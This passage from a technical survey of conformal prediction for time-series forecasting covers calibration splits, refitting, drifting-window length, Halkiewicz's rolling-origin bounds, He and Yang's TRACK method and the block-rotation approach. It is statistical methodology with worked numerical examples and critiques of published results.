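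Even after this update, the forecaster never trains on the newest m observations, because they are always in the calibration block. Rolling origins avoid this problem. At each past origin, the user fits the forecaster on the data available at that time and records its errors, so the final forecaster can train on all the data. But each score then comes from a different fitted model, and *conformalForecast* warns that this refitting can break the exchangeability of the scores.

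The effect is usually mild and makes the intervals slightly too wide. For example, suppose a linear regression has 20 independent normal inputs and unit noise, with 100 training observations at the first origin and 300 at the last. The early models are less accurate, so the calibrated threshold is a little too large for the final model, and a 90% interval covers about 91% of outcomes. A training window of fixed length avoids this difference because every model then has the same amount of data. It need not be the same length as the window of past scores.

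*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* tested rolling-origin calibration on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, using ARIMA models to forecast 12 months ahead with a target of 90% coverage. Calibrating each horizon on its own rolling errors reached the target and had the best interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for misses. A wrapper in a forecasting library, which also uses errors from several past windows, fell short of 90%. Because both methods use rolling errors, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the split. The electricity experiment by Lin and colleagues is better evidence of that effect because it changed only how the days were divided.

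### Leaving a gap after the training data

When errors are correlated, the first calibration errors can be too small because the forecaster has partly fitted the noise at the end of the training block. A gap between the training and calibration blocks excludes these errors but leaves some data unused. Barber and Pananjady's theorem on deleting early scores implies that the benefit of a gap is small when the calibration set is large.

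Suppose there are 500 scores and the first ten are all far too small. For 90% coverage, the rule takes the 451st smallest score, which is the 441st smallest of the other 490. If those 490 are exchangeable with the new score, coverage is 441/491, or 89.8%. A gap that drops the ten scores restores the 90% target, raising coverage by 0.2 percentage points but removing 2% of the calibration data. With only 50 scores, the same ten bad ones would lower coverage to 36/41, or 87.8%. A gap would then raise coverage by more than two points but remove a fifth of the scores.

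However, the user needs a gap when splitting forecast origins instead of time points. A training path that starts just before the calibration block extends into it, so the forecaster trains on outcomes that should be held out. For paths of length H, the user has to discard the H − 1 origins before the first calibration origin, which is 23 origins for hourly forecasts of the next day. Random or interleaved splits need a gap on both sides of every calibration stretch. Randomly assigning half of the time points to calibration would therefore leave hardly any training data.

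### Refitting after calibration

A chronological split puts the most recent data in the calibration block. Refitting the forecaster on all the data would train it on this block too, but keeping the old threshold after refitting invalidates the proof of coverage, because the calibration scores come from the original forecaster and the new score from the refitted one.

Refitting after calibration usually makes the interval too wide. If a regression with 20 inputs is fitted to 100 observations, calibrated on the next 100 and then refitted on all 200, its typical error falls by 6%, but the threshold and the interval's width stay the same. Coverage therefore rises to about 92%.

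Refitting can also lower coverage, because more data do not always improve a forecaster. Least-squares regression is extremely unstable when it has as many observations as inputs. If a regression with 150 inputs is fitted to 100 observations, calibrated on another 50 and refitted on all 150, its errors can be much larger than the threshold allows for. Rolling origins are safer for a user who intends to refit, because calibration then uses the errors of successive refitted models.

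### Choosing a model and scaling the data

Using the calibration block to choose a model as well makes the intervals too narrow. Suppose 20 forecasters are equally good, their errors are independent and each has 99 calibration scores. A 90% interval from any one of them, chosen in advance, has 90% coverage. If the user instead picks the forecaster with the narrowest interval, coverage falls to about 84%, because that forecaster's calibration errors were small by chance. With 999 scores each, coverage is about 88%. Real forecasters of the same series have correlated errors, so coverage usually falls less.

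The same applies to the score type, the length of the data window and any other setting. Diquigiovanni and colleagues chose their 90-day window from five lengths because it gave the narrowest 50% bands on the same 184 days they used to report coverage. They acknowledge that nobody could have done this in real time. A user can avoid the problem by dividing the series into three consecutive parts, for fitting, choosing settings and calibrating, or by choosing the settings with rolling-origin evaluation within the training part.

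Like the scales in a path score, constants that rescale the data should come from the training part. Constants computed from the whole series leak information about the future. If the user subtracts the mean of the whole series, a long stretch of high values early on signals that lower values must follow. If the user divides by its largest value, no calibration value can exceed 1, so a forecaster that never predicts above 1 appears safe even though the next heatwave can exceed every value in the record.

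### Complete seasons

Ajroldi, Diquigiovanni and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Bands for Two-Dimensional Functional Time Series*, forecast daily maps of sea level in the Black Sea and split the days at random into halves. They argue that a chronological split can be badly biased if the trend or the season differs between the two parts. This argument is weak for trends, because the forecaster will have to extrapolate the trend in use, so its errors on a later block are the relevant ones. It is better for seasons, because a forecaster calibrated only on winter may have to forecast summer.

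Suppose the errors of a load forecast are normal, with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts in the winter half of the year and 200 in the summer half. A 90% interval calibrated on winter alone is ±164 megawatts, and it covers only 59% of summer loads. Calibrating on a complete year gives about ±262 megawatts, which covers 90% of loads over the year, but about 99% in winter and 81% in summer. To get 90% in each season, the user has to calibrate the seasons separately, as Zhai and colleagues did for the hours of the day, or scale the errors by season. Both approaches need several years of data.

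Wang and Hyndman (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, give an example with monthly spending in cafes and restaurants in the Australian state of Victoria. They train on 20 years, calibrate on the next five and then move forward through the remaining 152 months. Because the calibration block covers whole years, it contains each calendar month five times.

A random split cannot add a season that is missing from the data window. In the gas market application, the training and calibration days for each forecast all came from the same 90 days. The bands had a coverage target of 75%, but they missed on 25 of the 61 days in September and October 2019, compared with only 20 of the other 123 days. Drawing the calibration days at random made them similar to the training days, but it could not make either set resemble the changed autumn market.

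### Outcomes that arrive late

A calibration block cannot include the most recent forecasts at every horizon, because the outcome of a forecast made h steps ahead is known at time T only if the forecast origin was T − h or earlier. *conformalForecast* illustrates this with forecasts up to four steps ahead that began seven steps ago. Seven errors are now available at horizon 1, but only four at horizon 4. A score for a whole path can be computed only once the last of its H outcomes is known.

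Backtests easily violate this rule because the analyst already has the full table of past errors. In the random walk, the ten-step error from origin T − 1 shares nine of its ten steps with the error from origin T, so the two have correlation 0.9. Including the earlier error in the calibration set for the later forecast uses information that nobody had at time T. At each origin, the backtest should calibrate only on errors whose outcomes would have been known by then.

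The usable errors carry much less information about the next one. Wang and Hyndman show that the errors of optimal h-step forecasts are approximately correlated only up to lag h − 1, so the delay excludes the errors that are correlated with the new one. In the random walk, the newest usable ten-step error comes from origin T − 10 and shares no steps with the error to be covered. The usable errors are still correlated with one another, which affects the effective size of the calibration set, the subject of a later section.

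The delay is more harmful under drift, because the newest errors would be the first to reflect the change. The way a market works can also make the delay longer than the forecast horizon. In the Italian gas market, the latest supply and demand curves available to a participant bidding for a given day are from eight days earlier, so the calibration set doesn't reflect a sudden market change for the first eight days.

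## How much data to hold out

A larger calibration set gives a more reliable threshold, but its oldest errors may come from conditions that no longer apply. In a single chronological split, it also leaves less data for fitting the forecaster. Rolling origins avoid this problem, so only the age of the errors limits the size of the calibration set.

### How many scores are enough

The coverage guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that might have arisen, but a user has only one, and all the forecasts calibrated on it share its threshold. Suppose the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution F. A threshold q then covers the next outcome with probability F(q). Applying F to each score gives a number that is uniform between 0 and 1, so the coverage is the k-th smallest of m uniform numbers. This has a Beta distribution with parameters k and m + 1 − k. Its mean is p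 = k/(m + 1), as in the rank argument, and its variance is

p(1 − p)/(m + 2).

For 90% intervals, this gives the following spread from one calibration set to another.

| Calibration scores | Standard deviation of coverage | Calibration sets that give less than 85% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 250 | 1.9 points | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | practically none |

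Higher coverage targets need more calibration scores. Reducing the standard deviation of coverage to a tenth of the accepted miss rate takes about 900 scores for 90% intervals and about 9,900 for 99% intervals. Interval width also varies between calibration sets. For normal errors, the half-width of a 90% interval has a standard deviation of about 9% of its mean with 100 scores and 3% with 1,000.

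Serial dependence increases this spread, because large errors arrive in clusters and a calibration block may contain too many clusters or too few. Mark each score as above or below the true 1 − α quantile, and let r_j be the correlation between marks j steps apart. The share of scores above the quantile then varies from block to block about as much as it would with

m_eff = m / (1 + 2r₁ + 2r₂ + …)

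independent scores. This is the effective number of scores. Forecasts several steps ahead have a low effective number even when the forecaster is ideal, because their errors overlap. For the ten-step errors of a random walk, the formula makes 500 of them worth about 100 independent errors.

In the storm example, thirty days of hourly scores are equivalent to about 45 independent ones, and a full year to about 520. The figure of 45 overstates how informative a thirty-day block is, because the formula accounts only for the variance and the distribution is lopsided. About 43% of thirty-day blocks contain no storm. They give thresholds of roughly 164 megawatts, which cover 87% of all hours, and a user could not detect the problem from the block alone. A user can estimate the correlations r_j from the calibration scores only if the block is long enough to contain several of the clusters.

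Dependence reduces coverage averaged over calibration blocks by much less than one would expect from these numbers. In Barber and Pananjady's simulations, the loss in average coverage was proportional to 1/m, while the spread between blocks shrinks only as 1/√m. With long memory, the spread shrinks even more slowly. For the Gaussian series with b = 0.6 described earlier, the effective number of scores grows like m^0.4, so ten times as many scores increase it only 2.5 times.

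### The window when errors drift

If the error distribution changes over time, using more scores also means using more outdated ones. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) analyses this trade-off for calibration with rolling origins. The procedure keeps only the m most recent absolute errors of the h-step forecasts. Its margin is the smallest value for which at least a share 1 − α of these errors are no larger.

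The analysis makes four assumptions. First, the error distribution must change gradually. Under steady drift, the share of errors below any threshold differs between two dates by at most L times the fraction of the record that separates them. Second, dependence must fade fast enough for the mixing coefficients to have a finite sum. Third, the density of the errors near the threshold must be neither zero nor unbounded. Fourth, the fitted forecaster's errors must be close to those of an ideal one.

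For a record of length T, the coverage error is then at most

Γ/√m + L·m/T,

plus smaller terms that do not affect the choice of window. The first part is noise in the estimated quantile, and Γ grows with the dependence between errors. The second part is bias from drift. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives Γ/(2m^(3/2)) = L/T, so the best window is

m* = (ΓT/2L)^(2/3).

The best window grows like T^(2/3), and the coverage error shrinks like T^(−1/3). For T = 1,000, T^(2/3) is 100, but the unknown factor (Γ/2L)^(2/3) can move the best window far from that. Suppose Γ = 0.5, its value for independent errors with a constant density near the threshold. Suppose also that L = 0.25, so the share of errors below a threshold can shift by 25 percentage points over the whole record. The factor is then 1, and the best window of 100 errors bounds the coverage error at 7.5 points. Windows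 of 50 or 200 give about 8.4 points, so the exact choice matters little, but using all 1,000 errors gives 26.6.

The best window is shorter when the drift is rougher. If the distribution can shift in proportion to the square root of the elapsed time, the best window is of order T^(1/2), or about 32 for T = 1,000.

The power of T appears because L measures drift over the whole record. If the distribution shifts by up to d per time step, then L = dT and the best window is (Γ/2d)^(2/3), which does not depend on T. Ten more years of data from a series that drifts at the same speed are therefore no reason to lengthen the window.

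Since nobody knows Γ or L, Halkiewicz recommends choosing the window by the Winkler interval score. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. An interval 1,000 megawatts wide that misses by 50 megawatts scores 2,000. The user computes each candidate window's average score on a held-out stretch of past errors and picks the window with the lowest average. Halkiewicz proves that, with enough held-out errors, the chosen window does almost as well as the best candidate.

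### Six real series and 93 from a competition

Halkiewicz tested the procedure on six series at horizons of 1, 5 and 22 steps, using an autoregression and a model that also predicts volatility (ARMA-GARCH) as forecasters. In the 36 comparisons with calibration on all past errors, the recent window had the better interval score 31 times, with a median improvement of 12.3%. Halkiewicz places all five losses among the one-step forecasts of macroeconomic series. However, two such series and two forecasters give only four comparisons, so at least one loss must lie elsewhere.

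The table shows the windows with the best interval score for one-step forecasts by the autoregression.

| Series | T | T^(2/3) | Best window | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation | 471 | 61 | 258 | 89.8% |
| US unemployment | 517 | 64 | 212 | 89.4% |
| S&P 500 returns | 6,216 | 338 | 17 | 88.9% |
| Changes in the VIX volatility index | 6,451 | 347 | 17 | 89.0% |
| Warsaw WIG20 returns | 6,451 | 347 | 17 | 88.3% |
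| European electricity load | 7,333 | 377 | 1,748 | 90.3% |

None of the windows is near T^(2/3). Three are a twentieth of it and the others are three to five times as large. For the financial series, the score was still improving at the shortest window tested. Their coverage is just below 90%, as expected from a quantile rule that omits the "+ 1" for the new case. With 17 errors, the rule takes the 16th smallest, which covers with probability 16/18, or 88.9%, even when the errors are exchangeable.

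The paper attributes the short financial windows to volatility clustering, which raises Γ and, it claims, shortens the best window. But under its own formula, the best window m* gets longer as Γ increases. A better explanation is that the interval score improves when interval widths follow the current size of the errors, which the coverage bound doesn't measure. In the storm example the error distribution never drifts, so the longest possible window minimises the bound. A window of the last day or so can still have a better interval score because its intervals widen during storms and narrow after them. Choosing a window by interval score therefore may not minimise the coverage bound.

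At horizons of 1 and 5 steps, coverage was within two points of 90% on every series. At 22 steps, only half the results were that close, and the autoregression's coverage for unemployment fell to 81%. The procedure listed in the paper calibrates on the errors from origins T − 1, T − 2 and so on, but at horizon h, the outcomes of the newest h − 1 forecasts are still unknown at time T. If the experiments followed the listing, the results at 5 and 22 steps used future data.

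To test the exponent on T, Halkiewicz found the best window for each of 93 series from the M4 forecasting competition, with lengths from about 20 to 9,000, and regressed the log of the window on log T. The slope was 0.776, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.710 to 0.841, which excludes 2/3. With a separate intercept for each frequency, from yearly to daily, the slope was 0.614, with an interval of 0.424 to 0.805. Within single frequencies, the slope ranged from 0.237 for weekly series to 1.483 for quarterly ones.

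Even the slope of 0.614 is weak support for the theory. The 30 candidate windows for each series ran from 0.1 to 4.0 times T^(2/3), so picking one at random would also produce a slope of about 2/3. The evidence supports using recent errors for many series, but it does not establish a formula for how many errors to use.

### The claimed lower bound

Halkiewicz also states that no conformal procedure can have a worst-case coverage error smaller than order T^(−1/3) under steady drift. A useless rule refutes this claim. It ignores the data and predicts the whole real line with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. It covers every outcome with probability exactly 1 − α, so its coverage error is zero for every distribution. A lower bound of this kind would also have to limit the width of the region.

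The proof compares a series of standard normal values with one whose mean rises to a small value Δ near the end. By symmetry, the correct half-widths for the two series differ in proportion to Δ², not Δ as the proof assumes. This is why moving the centre by 0.2 standard deviations in the earlier example widened the interval by only 2%.

A rolling window can also achieve an average coverage error of smaller order than the supposed limit of T^(−1/3). Suppose the forecaster is fixed and the scores are independent, and let F be the distribution function of the new score. If the distribution function of every calibration score is within δ of F, then applying F to each calibration score gives a value within δ of a uniform random variable. Average coverage under the usual conformal rule is therefore within δ of k/(m + 1). Under steady drift, δ is at most L·m/T, so the average coverage error is at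 most L·m/T + 1/(m + 1). Choosing m of order √T makes this bound of order T^(−1/2).

The T^(2/3) window is still reasonable for a user who cares about the coverage obtained from one particular calibration set. That coverage typically deviates from the average by an amount of order 1/√m, and the formula balances this spread against the drift.

### Sliding windows and regimes

Weather forecasters used sliding windows long before conformal methods were common in time series. They correct the bias and spread of their simulations with statistical models that they refit each day on the most recent few weeks. Some instead use past days with the same weather regime, such as the same prevailing wind. This lets them use relevant errors from further back, but they have fewer of these errors when the regime is rare.

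In finance, the window has to react to sudden changes in volatility. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (Aich, Aich and Jain, 2025) forecast the next return of 13 financial series from the latest 252 returns. It trained boosted trees on the oldest 192 and calibrated on the newest 60, aiming to cover 95% of returns. Over 1,448 forecasts, the intervals covered 95.2% of S&P 500 returns. From February to April 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets, they covered only 44 of 55, or 80%.

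With 60 scores and a target of 95%, the threshold is the third-largest score. After two extreme days, the threshold is still only the largest score from before the crisis. With so few scores, coverage is also imprecise in quiet periods. Its standard deviation is 2.7 points even when the scores are independent.

The same study tested filtered historical simulation, an older method that divides past errors by a volatility model's estimates and takes quantiles of up to 500 of these scaled errors. It covered 94.5% of S&P 500 returns during the crisis. Over all 1,448 dates, its average interval score was 5.99, compared with 7.12 for the 60-score method. For gold, however, it covered only 80% of returns during the crisis, compared with 87.3% for the 60-score method.

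Halkiewicz's theory suggests why scaling can help. If only the scale of the errors changes, dividing them by a good estimate of that scale removes the drift, so the longest window is best. The comparison by Aich and colleagues does not isolate the effect of scaling, because the two methods also use different forecasters. In Halkiewicz's own tests, scaling made the intervals only slightly narrower with the ARMA-GARCH forecaster. With the autoregression, which supplies no volatility estimates, the scaled and unscaled versions were identical.

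Sampling noise alone does not explain the varying coverage in New York either. Two years of errors give about 730 scores for each hour of the day. If the scores were independent, coverage would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, but yearly coverage ranged from 83.3% to 93.4%.

### The share taken from training

When a record of fixed length is split chronologically, each case used for calibration is one fewer for training the forecaster. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (Das, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2026) derives the split that gives the shortest intervals on average when the data are independent. If the errors have a symmetric distribution, imperfect fitting widens the interval in proportion to the forecaster's mean squared estimation error. Calibration on m cases widens it in proportion to 1/m. The best split makes the two effects comparable in size,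 so it depends on how quickly the estimation error falls with more training data.

The estimation error of a linear regression falls like 1/n, where n is the number of training cases, so training and calibration should each get a fixed share of the data. Kernel regression, which averages the outcomes of nearby cases, learns more slowly as the number of inputs d grows. It needs n to grow like m^(1 + d/4), where m is the number of calibration cases, or m^2.25 for five inputs. In simulations with five inputs and 1,000 repetitions per setting, a roughly equal split gave the shortest intervals for linear regression. For kernel regression and neural networks with 2,000 cases, using about nine tenths of the data for training gave the shortest intervals.

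Das and colleagues also propose a way to find the split without repeatedly fitting a model on all the data. The user tries several splits on small subsamples to find the best training share, then uses the theoretical growth rate to extrapolate to the full sample. For data on concrete strength, the best average share in subsamples of 206 cases was 0.66. Extrapolating to all 824 cases gave 0.88, consistent with the widths they measured on the full set.

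The choice often affects width less than one might expect from these shares. For a linear regression with normal errors and 90% intervals, fitting d inputs on n cases adds a fraction of roughly d/(2n) to the width, and calibrating on m cases adds roughly 2.4/m. With five inputs and 2,000 cases, equal halves make the interval about 0.5% wider than ideal, and a 90/10 split makes it about 1.3% wider. However, cutting the calibration set from 1,000 to 200 cases more than doubles the spread of coverage, from 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. A user who wants reliable coverage from one calibration set therefore has reason to hold out more cases than would minimize width. Serial dependence in time series complicates the choice further because it can reduce the information in both blocks.

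Many studies hold out a round percentage of their data for calibration. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues, 2025) predicts how the volumes of two brain structures change over successive clinic visits. It keeps 10% of its 2,200 subjects for testing and uses 20% of the rest, 396 subjects, for calibration. Each subject gives one score, the largest scaled error over all their visits. If the subjects are independent, the coverage of 90% bands calibrated on 396 scores has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

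A calibration set that is large enough for overall coverage may be too small for coverage within groups. Bands calibrated on everyone fell short of 90% for some groups, including Asian subjects and people with two copies of APOE4, a genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. Tassopoulou and colleagues calibrated each group separately, which restored average coverage. But the data included only 87 Asian subjects, so about 16 of them would have been in each calibration set. With 16 scores, the threshold for 90% coverage is the largest score, and coverage varies between such sets with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Calibrating separately by season or weather regime also splits the scores into smaller sets.

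### A poor centre sets a floor on width

Lengthening the calibration block cannot make a badly fitted forecaster precise. Zhai and colleagues examined this in their third simulation study, where they used the average of the training block to forecast a long-memory Gaussian series with b = 0.9. They used training blocks of 64 to 1,024 values and calibration blocks up to thousands of times as long.

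At first, each fourfold increase in calibration data halved the part of the width error that came from calibration. The total error then levelled off within 8% of the error that would remain with infinitely many calibration scores. This limit is close to 1.645 times the mean squared error of the centre.

Only more training data lowered the floor on the width error. When the training block grew from 64 to 1,024 values, the width error with the largest calibration blocks fell by a factor of 8.6. Theory predicts that the error declines like n^(−0.8), where n is the size of the training block, which gives a factor of 9.2.

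Zhai and colleagues also prove a lower bound for this model, for centres such as the mean or median that shift with the data and never fall when an observation rises. Once the calibration block is large enough relative to the training block (m of order n^1.6 log n when b = 0.9), the average width error is at least a constant times n^(−(2b−1)) + rₘ, where rₘ is the calibration rate given earlier. Their upper bound has the same form, so the rate is exact in this regime. Increasing m shrinks only rₘ, because the first term depends entirely on how well the training block locates the centre.

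## Calibration paths cut from one long series

A region for a whole future path needs scores from whole past paths, and with a single series all of those paths come from one record. Suppose a load forecaster has 1,000 held-out hours and the path is the next 24 hours. Cutting the record into non-overlapping paths gives 41 of them. Starting a path at every hour gives 977, but neighbouring paths then share 23 of their 24 values. Forty-one scores are enough for a 90% region, but its coverage has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points even when the scores are independent. A 98% region needs at least 49 scores, so with 41 the quantile rule gives an infinite region. With 977 scores the rule gives a finite region at either level, but the scores from neighbouring paths are largely redundant.

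### What overlap does to the errors

Errors several steps ahead are correlated even when the forecaster is ideal, as the random walk showed. To see how far the correlation reaches in general, write the series as a sum of independent shocks,

Yₜ = εₜ + ψ₁εₜ₋₁ + ψ₂εₜ₋₂ + …

At origin t, the ideal forecaster knows every shock up to t and none after it. Its h-step error is therefore

εₜ₊ₕ + ψ₁εₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + ψₕ₋₁εₜ₊₁,

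which contains the h shocks from t + 1 to t + h. The h-step error from an origin s steps later contains the shocks from t + s + 1 to t + s + h. The two errors have h − s shocks in common if s is less than h, and none otherwise. They are generally correlated up to lag h − 1 and independent beyond it. In the autoregression with coefficient 0.9, one-step errors are independent, but 24-step errors have correlation 0.90 at lag 1, 0.26 at lag 12 and 0.02 at lag 23.

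If the series is pure noise, all the ψ are zero and h-step errors from different origins are unrelated, but the scores of overlapping paths still share errors. Suppose there are 1,000 independent errors and each path's score is its largest absolute error. Two neighbouring 24-hour paths cover 25 hours between them, and their scores are equal unless the largest of the 25 absolute errors falls in the first or last hour, so they are equal 92% of the time. By the earlier formula for the effective number of scores, the 977 overlapping scores are equivalent to about 41 independent ones for a 90% region, the same as the number of non-overlapping paths.

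The effect is clearer for the 98% region. The rule takes the 959th smallest of the 977 scores, which is the 19th largest. The largest error usually appears in 24 paths, so the top 24 scores are equal and the threshold is the largest error in the record. A new path stays below it with a probability of about 97.6%. The largest score from 41 separate paths would be practically the same threshold, with the same coverage, but the rule for separate paths returns an infinite region because 97.6% is less than 98%.

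Overlapping paths add some information when the score is smoother, such as the average squared error over the path, because that score changes a little with every step.

### TRACK: a joint score scaled by recent errors

TRACK, which Siyuan He and Yuhong Yang propose in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, uses every overlapping path and bounds what the overlap can cost. Its score for a path is

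R = (1/H) × (e₁²/S₁ + … + e_H²/S_H),

where eⱼ is the error at horizon j and Sⱼ is the average squared j-step error over the M most recent time steps before the path begins. A score near 1 means that the path's errors were about as large as recent ones. The region contains every path whose score is at most a threshold q, so it is an ellipsoid whose half-width at horizon j is √(HqSⱼ) when the forecasts at all other horizons are exact. Unlike the ellipsoids based on the Mahalanobis distance, it isn't tilted, so it takes no account of whether errors at neighbouring horizons tend to have the same sign.

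TRACK takes the scales for each path, including the new one, from errors already known at that path's origin, so they do not need to come from the training data.

The threshold is a weighted quantile of past scores. A kernel gives more weight to scores from origins where conditions, such as the temperature, were close to the current ones. The rule assigns no weight to the new case, so it has no exact guarantee even for exchangeable scores.

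He and Yang compare the region with an ideal one that uses the true quantile of the score under the current conditions. They bound the probability that the future path lies in one region but not in the other. With a suitable kernel width, this probability is at most a constant times

n^(−ζ/(2ζ + d)) + √(D/n).

Here n is the number of complete scores, d is the number of variables that set the weights, and ζ, at most 1, measures how smoothly the score's distribution changes with those variables. The first term comes from having to learn that change. The second comes from overlap between scores, since each score depends on D + 1 consecutive observations, where D = M + L + 2H − 2 and L is the length of the rolling window on which the forecaster trains.

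For example, with 4,000 observations, ten-step paths, a training window of 100, scales from 50 past errors and one weighting variable with ζ = 1, D is 168 and the two terms are 0.06 and 0.21 before the constant. If the forecaster was trained elsewhere and has no memory, L is zero and the second term falls to 0.13. Lengthening the path from 10 to 24 steps adds only 28 to D. A long training window therefore increases this bound more than a long horizon does.

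The penalty for memory in Barber and Pananjady's bound is proportional to L/n, which is much less than √(L/n), but the bound applies only to average coverage. TRACK's criterion includes every disagreement with the ideal region, so it also applies to coverage within groups of cases. If a group of conditions occurs with probability P, coverage within it is off by at most the bound divided by P, so the bound is ten times as large for a group that makes up a tenth of the record. A further theorem covers the path at a single value of the conditions, but its constant depends on that value.

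All of this requires a stationary series whose mixing coefficients fall faster than the inverse square of the lag. The forecaster may train on the entire past instead of a rolling window if its forecasts stay close to those of some rolling-window forecaster. The bound then grows by the allowed difference between the two forecasters' forecasts and the probability that the actual difference is larger.

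### Why the length of the window does not settle the difficulty

He and Yang also prove a lower bound. For some ways of computing a score from D + 1 consecutive observations, no method of choosing the threshold can guarantee an error of smaller order than the one above. The useless rule that refuted the lower bound in the previous section is not a counterexample to this one, because it differs from the ideal 90% region 18% of the time.

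The matching bounds hold for the worst score with a given window. For a particular score the answer can be very different. He and Yang construct families of scores that all span D + 1 observations but whose best achievable errors are of order

n^(−ζ/(2ζ + d)) + √(s/n),

where s can be any whole number from 1 to D, as long as D is at most a fixed fraction of the record. At s = 1, a long window costs nothing extra. The autoregression forecast as 0.9 times its last value is a simple case of the same kind, since the forecaster looks back but its errors are independent.

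√(D/n) is therefore an upper bound. A forecaster that refits on the last 100 hours adds 100 to D even if each refit barely changes the forecast. But the theory gives no way to measure s for a real forecaster, so the user can't replace the bound with a tighter one.

### Simulations, wind power and bicycle hire

In the one-step simulations, each series had 5,000 values, the last 1,000 were for testing, and the target coverage was 90%. When the noise had constant variance, TRACK had nothing to adapt to and covered 89.4% of outcomes, with intervals about as wide as those from split conformal prediction. When the variance depended on two covariates, split conformal prediction covered 99.5% of outcomes in the calmest quarter of the covariate range and 70.6% in the noisiest. TRACK covered between 89.3% and 90.0% in all four quarters, and its intervals were on average 9% narrower than those from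 split conformal prediction.

For paths, the simulation compared TRACK with Bonferroni boxes. With the same covariate-dependent noise and three steps, the boxes covered between 82.4% and 93.1% in the four quarters, while TRACK covered 89.6% to 89.8%. With ten steps, the boxes' coverage was already fairly even, at 88.4% to 91.2%. The covariates were independent over time, so the conditions known at the origin gave information about only the first of the ten steps.

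The local weights can also produce very large regions. When few past origins resemble the current one, a single extreme score can set the threshold. In the hardest simulation, which combined a nonlinear relationship with persistent volatility, the average size (the H-th root of the volume) of TRACK's three-step regions was 112.6, compared with 38.7 for the boxes, although TRACK's median size was smaller.

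The real data were hourly output from the Hackberry wind project in Texas and hourly rentals from the Capital Bikeshare scheme in Washington. A random forest, refitted on the last 100 hours, made the forecasts. The tests used the last 2,000 forecast origins. The regions in the table are the four quarters of the range of the two weighting variables.

| Data and path length | Method | Path coverage | Lowest and highest regional coverage | Average size |
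|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 3 hours | TRACK | 90.0% | 87.7%, 91.0% | 127 |
| Wind, 3 hours | Bonferroni | 96.5% | 91.1%, 97.6% | 152 |
| Wind, 10 hours | TRACK | 90.4% | 84.3%, 91.7% | 205 |
| Wind, 10 hours | Bonferroni | 97.8% | 96.3%, 98.2% | 235 |
| Bicycles, 3 hours | TRACK | 90.2% | 89.4%, 92.4% | 2.35 |
| Bicycles, 3 hours | Bonferroni | 92.3% | 86.3%, 100% | 2.65 |
| Bicycles, 10 hours | TRACK | 89.5% | 88.4%, 97.0% | 3.93 |
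| Bicycles, 10 hours | Bonferroni | 90.8% | 87.6%, 100% | 3.99 |

The paper reports standard deviations close to zero for these figures, but they come from 100 runs on the same series and measure only the randomness of the forests. Two thousand overlapping ten-hour paths carry roughly as much information as 200 separate ones, so measured coverage has a standard deviation of about two points. The gap on the wind data is far larger than that, unlike the gap on the ten-hour bicycle paths.

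TRACK's regions are smaller for two reasons that have little to do with using a single series. The Bonferroni boxes on the wind data cover the true path far more often than required, and for ten independent normal errors the ellipsoid's shape alone reduces the size by 15%. In the simulation with constant variance, TRACK's ten-step regions were only 8% smaller than the boxes, so estimating scales and weights offset some of that advantage. The tests do not include a box built from the largest scaled error, which would have been a fairer comparison.

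### Rotating the series

Shuffling single values destroys serial dependence. In 2018 Victor Chernozhukov, Kaspar Wüthrich and Yinchu Zhu proposed rearranging a series only in ways that keep neighbours together. *JANET* describes their method as cutting the series into blocks of b values and rotating it one block at a time, so that values dropped from one end reappear at the other. A series of length ℓ has d = ℓ/b rotations, including the original order.

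To test a candidate future path y, the method appends it to the series and computes a score A from the errors on the last H values. It does the same for each rotated copy, whose last H values are a stretch from somewhere in the past. The p-value is the share of rotations that score at least as high as the original order:

p(y) = (1/d) × (number of rotations j with Aⱼ ≥ A).

The region contains every path with p(y) above α.

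The count always includes the original order, which is one of the d rotations, so p(y) is never below 1/d. If α is smaller than 1/d, the method cannot exclude any path, and the region is infinite. With 984 held-out hours, 24 candidate values and blocks of 24, there are 42 rotations and the smallest p-value is 2.4%, so a 98% region is infinite, as it was with 41 separate paths. Blocks of a single hour use all 1,000 held-out hours and give 1,024 rotations, which correspond to overlapping paths. Changing the block length therefore moves the method between separate and overlapping paths but adds no information to the series.

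The p-value is exact when rotating the series changes neither its joint distribution nor the fitted forecaster. The original order is then as likely as any other rotation to have the highest score, and the true path has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. Independent, identically distributed values meet the first condition. An autocorrelated series usually doesn't, because rotation places the last value next to the first, and those two values are not consecutive in time.

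The circle also limits how much coverage the ordinary quantile rule can lose on the 977 overlapping paths in the noise example. The circle has 1,024 paths: the 977 calibration paths, the new path and 46 others. At a 90% target, a miss means that at most 96 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. Even if the 46 other paths all score at least as high too, the new path is among the top 143 of 1,024. The probability of that is at most 14.0%, so coverage is at least 86.0%.

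For dependent data, the validity is approximate and rests on two conditions. The scores of the rotated copies must have nearly the same distribution as the true score, which holds for long stretches of a strongly mixing series. The fitted forecaster's scores must also be close to those of an ideal one. *JANET* adapts the theorem to a forecaster trained once on separate data and bounds the coverage error by

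6δ₁ + 4δ₂ + 2D(δ₂ + 2√δ₂) + γ₁ + γ₂.

Here δ₁ is the largest gap between the two score distributions, δ₂ is the error from imperfect fitting, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the probabilities that these limits fail. D now stands for the highest density of the ideal score. With δ₁ = 0.01, δ₂ = 0.001 and D = 1, the bound is 19 percentage points before adding the failure probabilities. The theorem shows that coverage approaches the target as the record grows, but it guarantees little for a given record.

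### JANET on a single series

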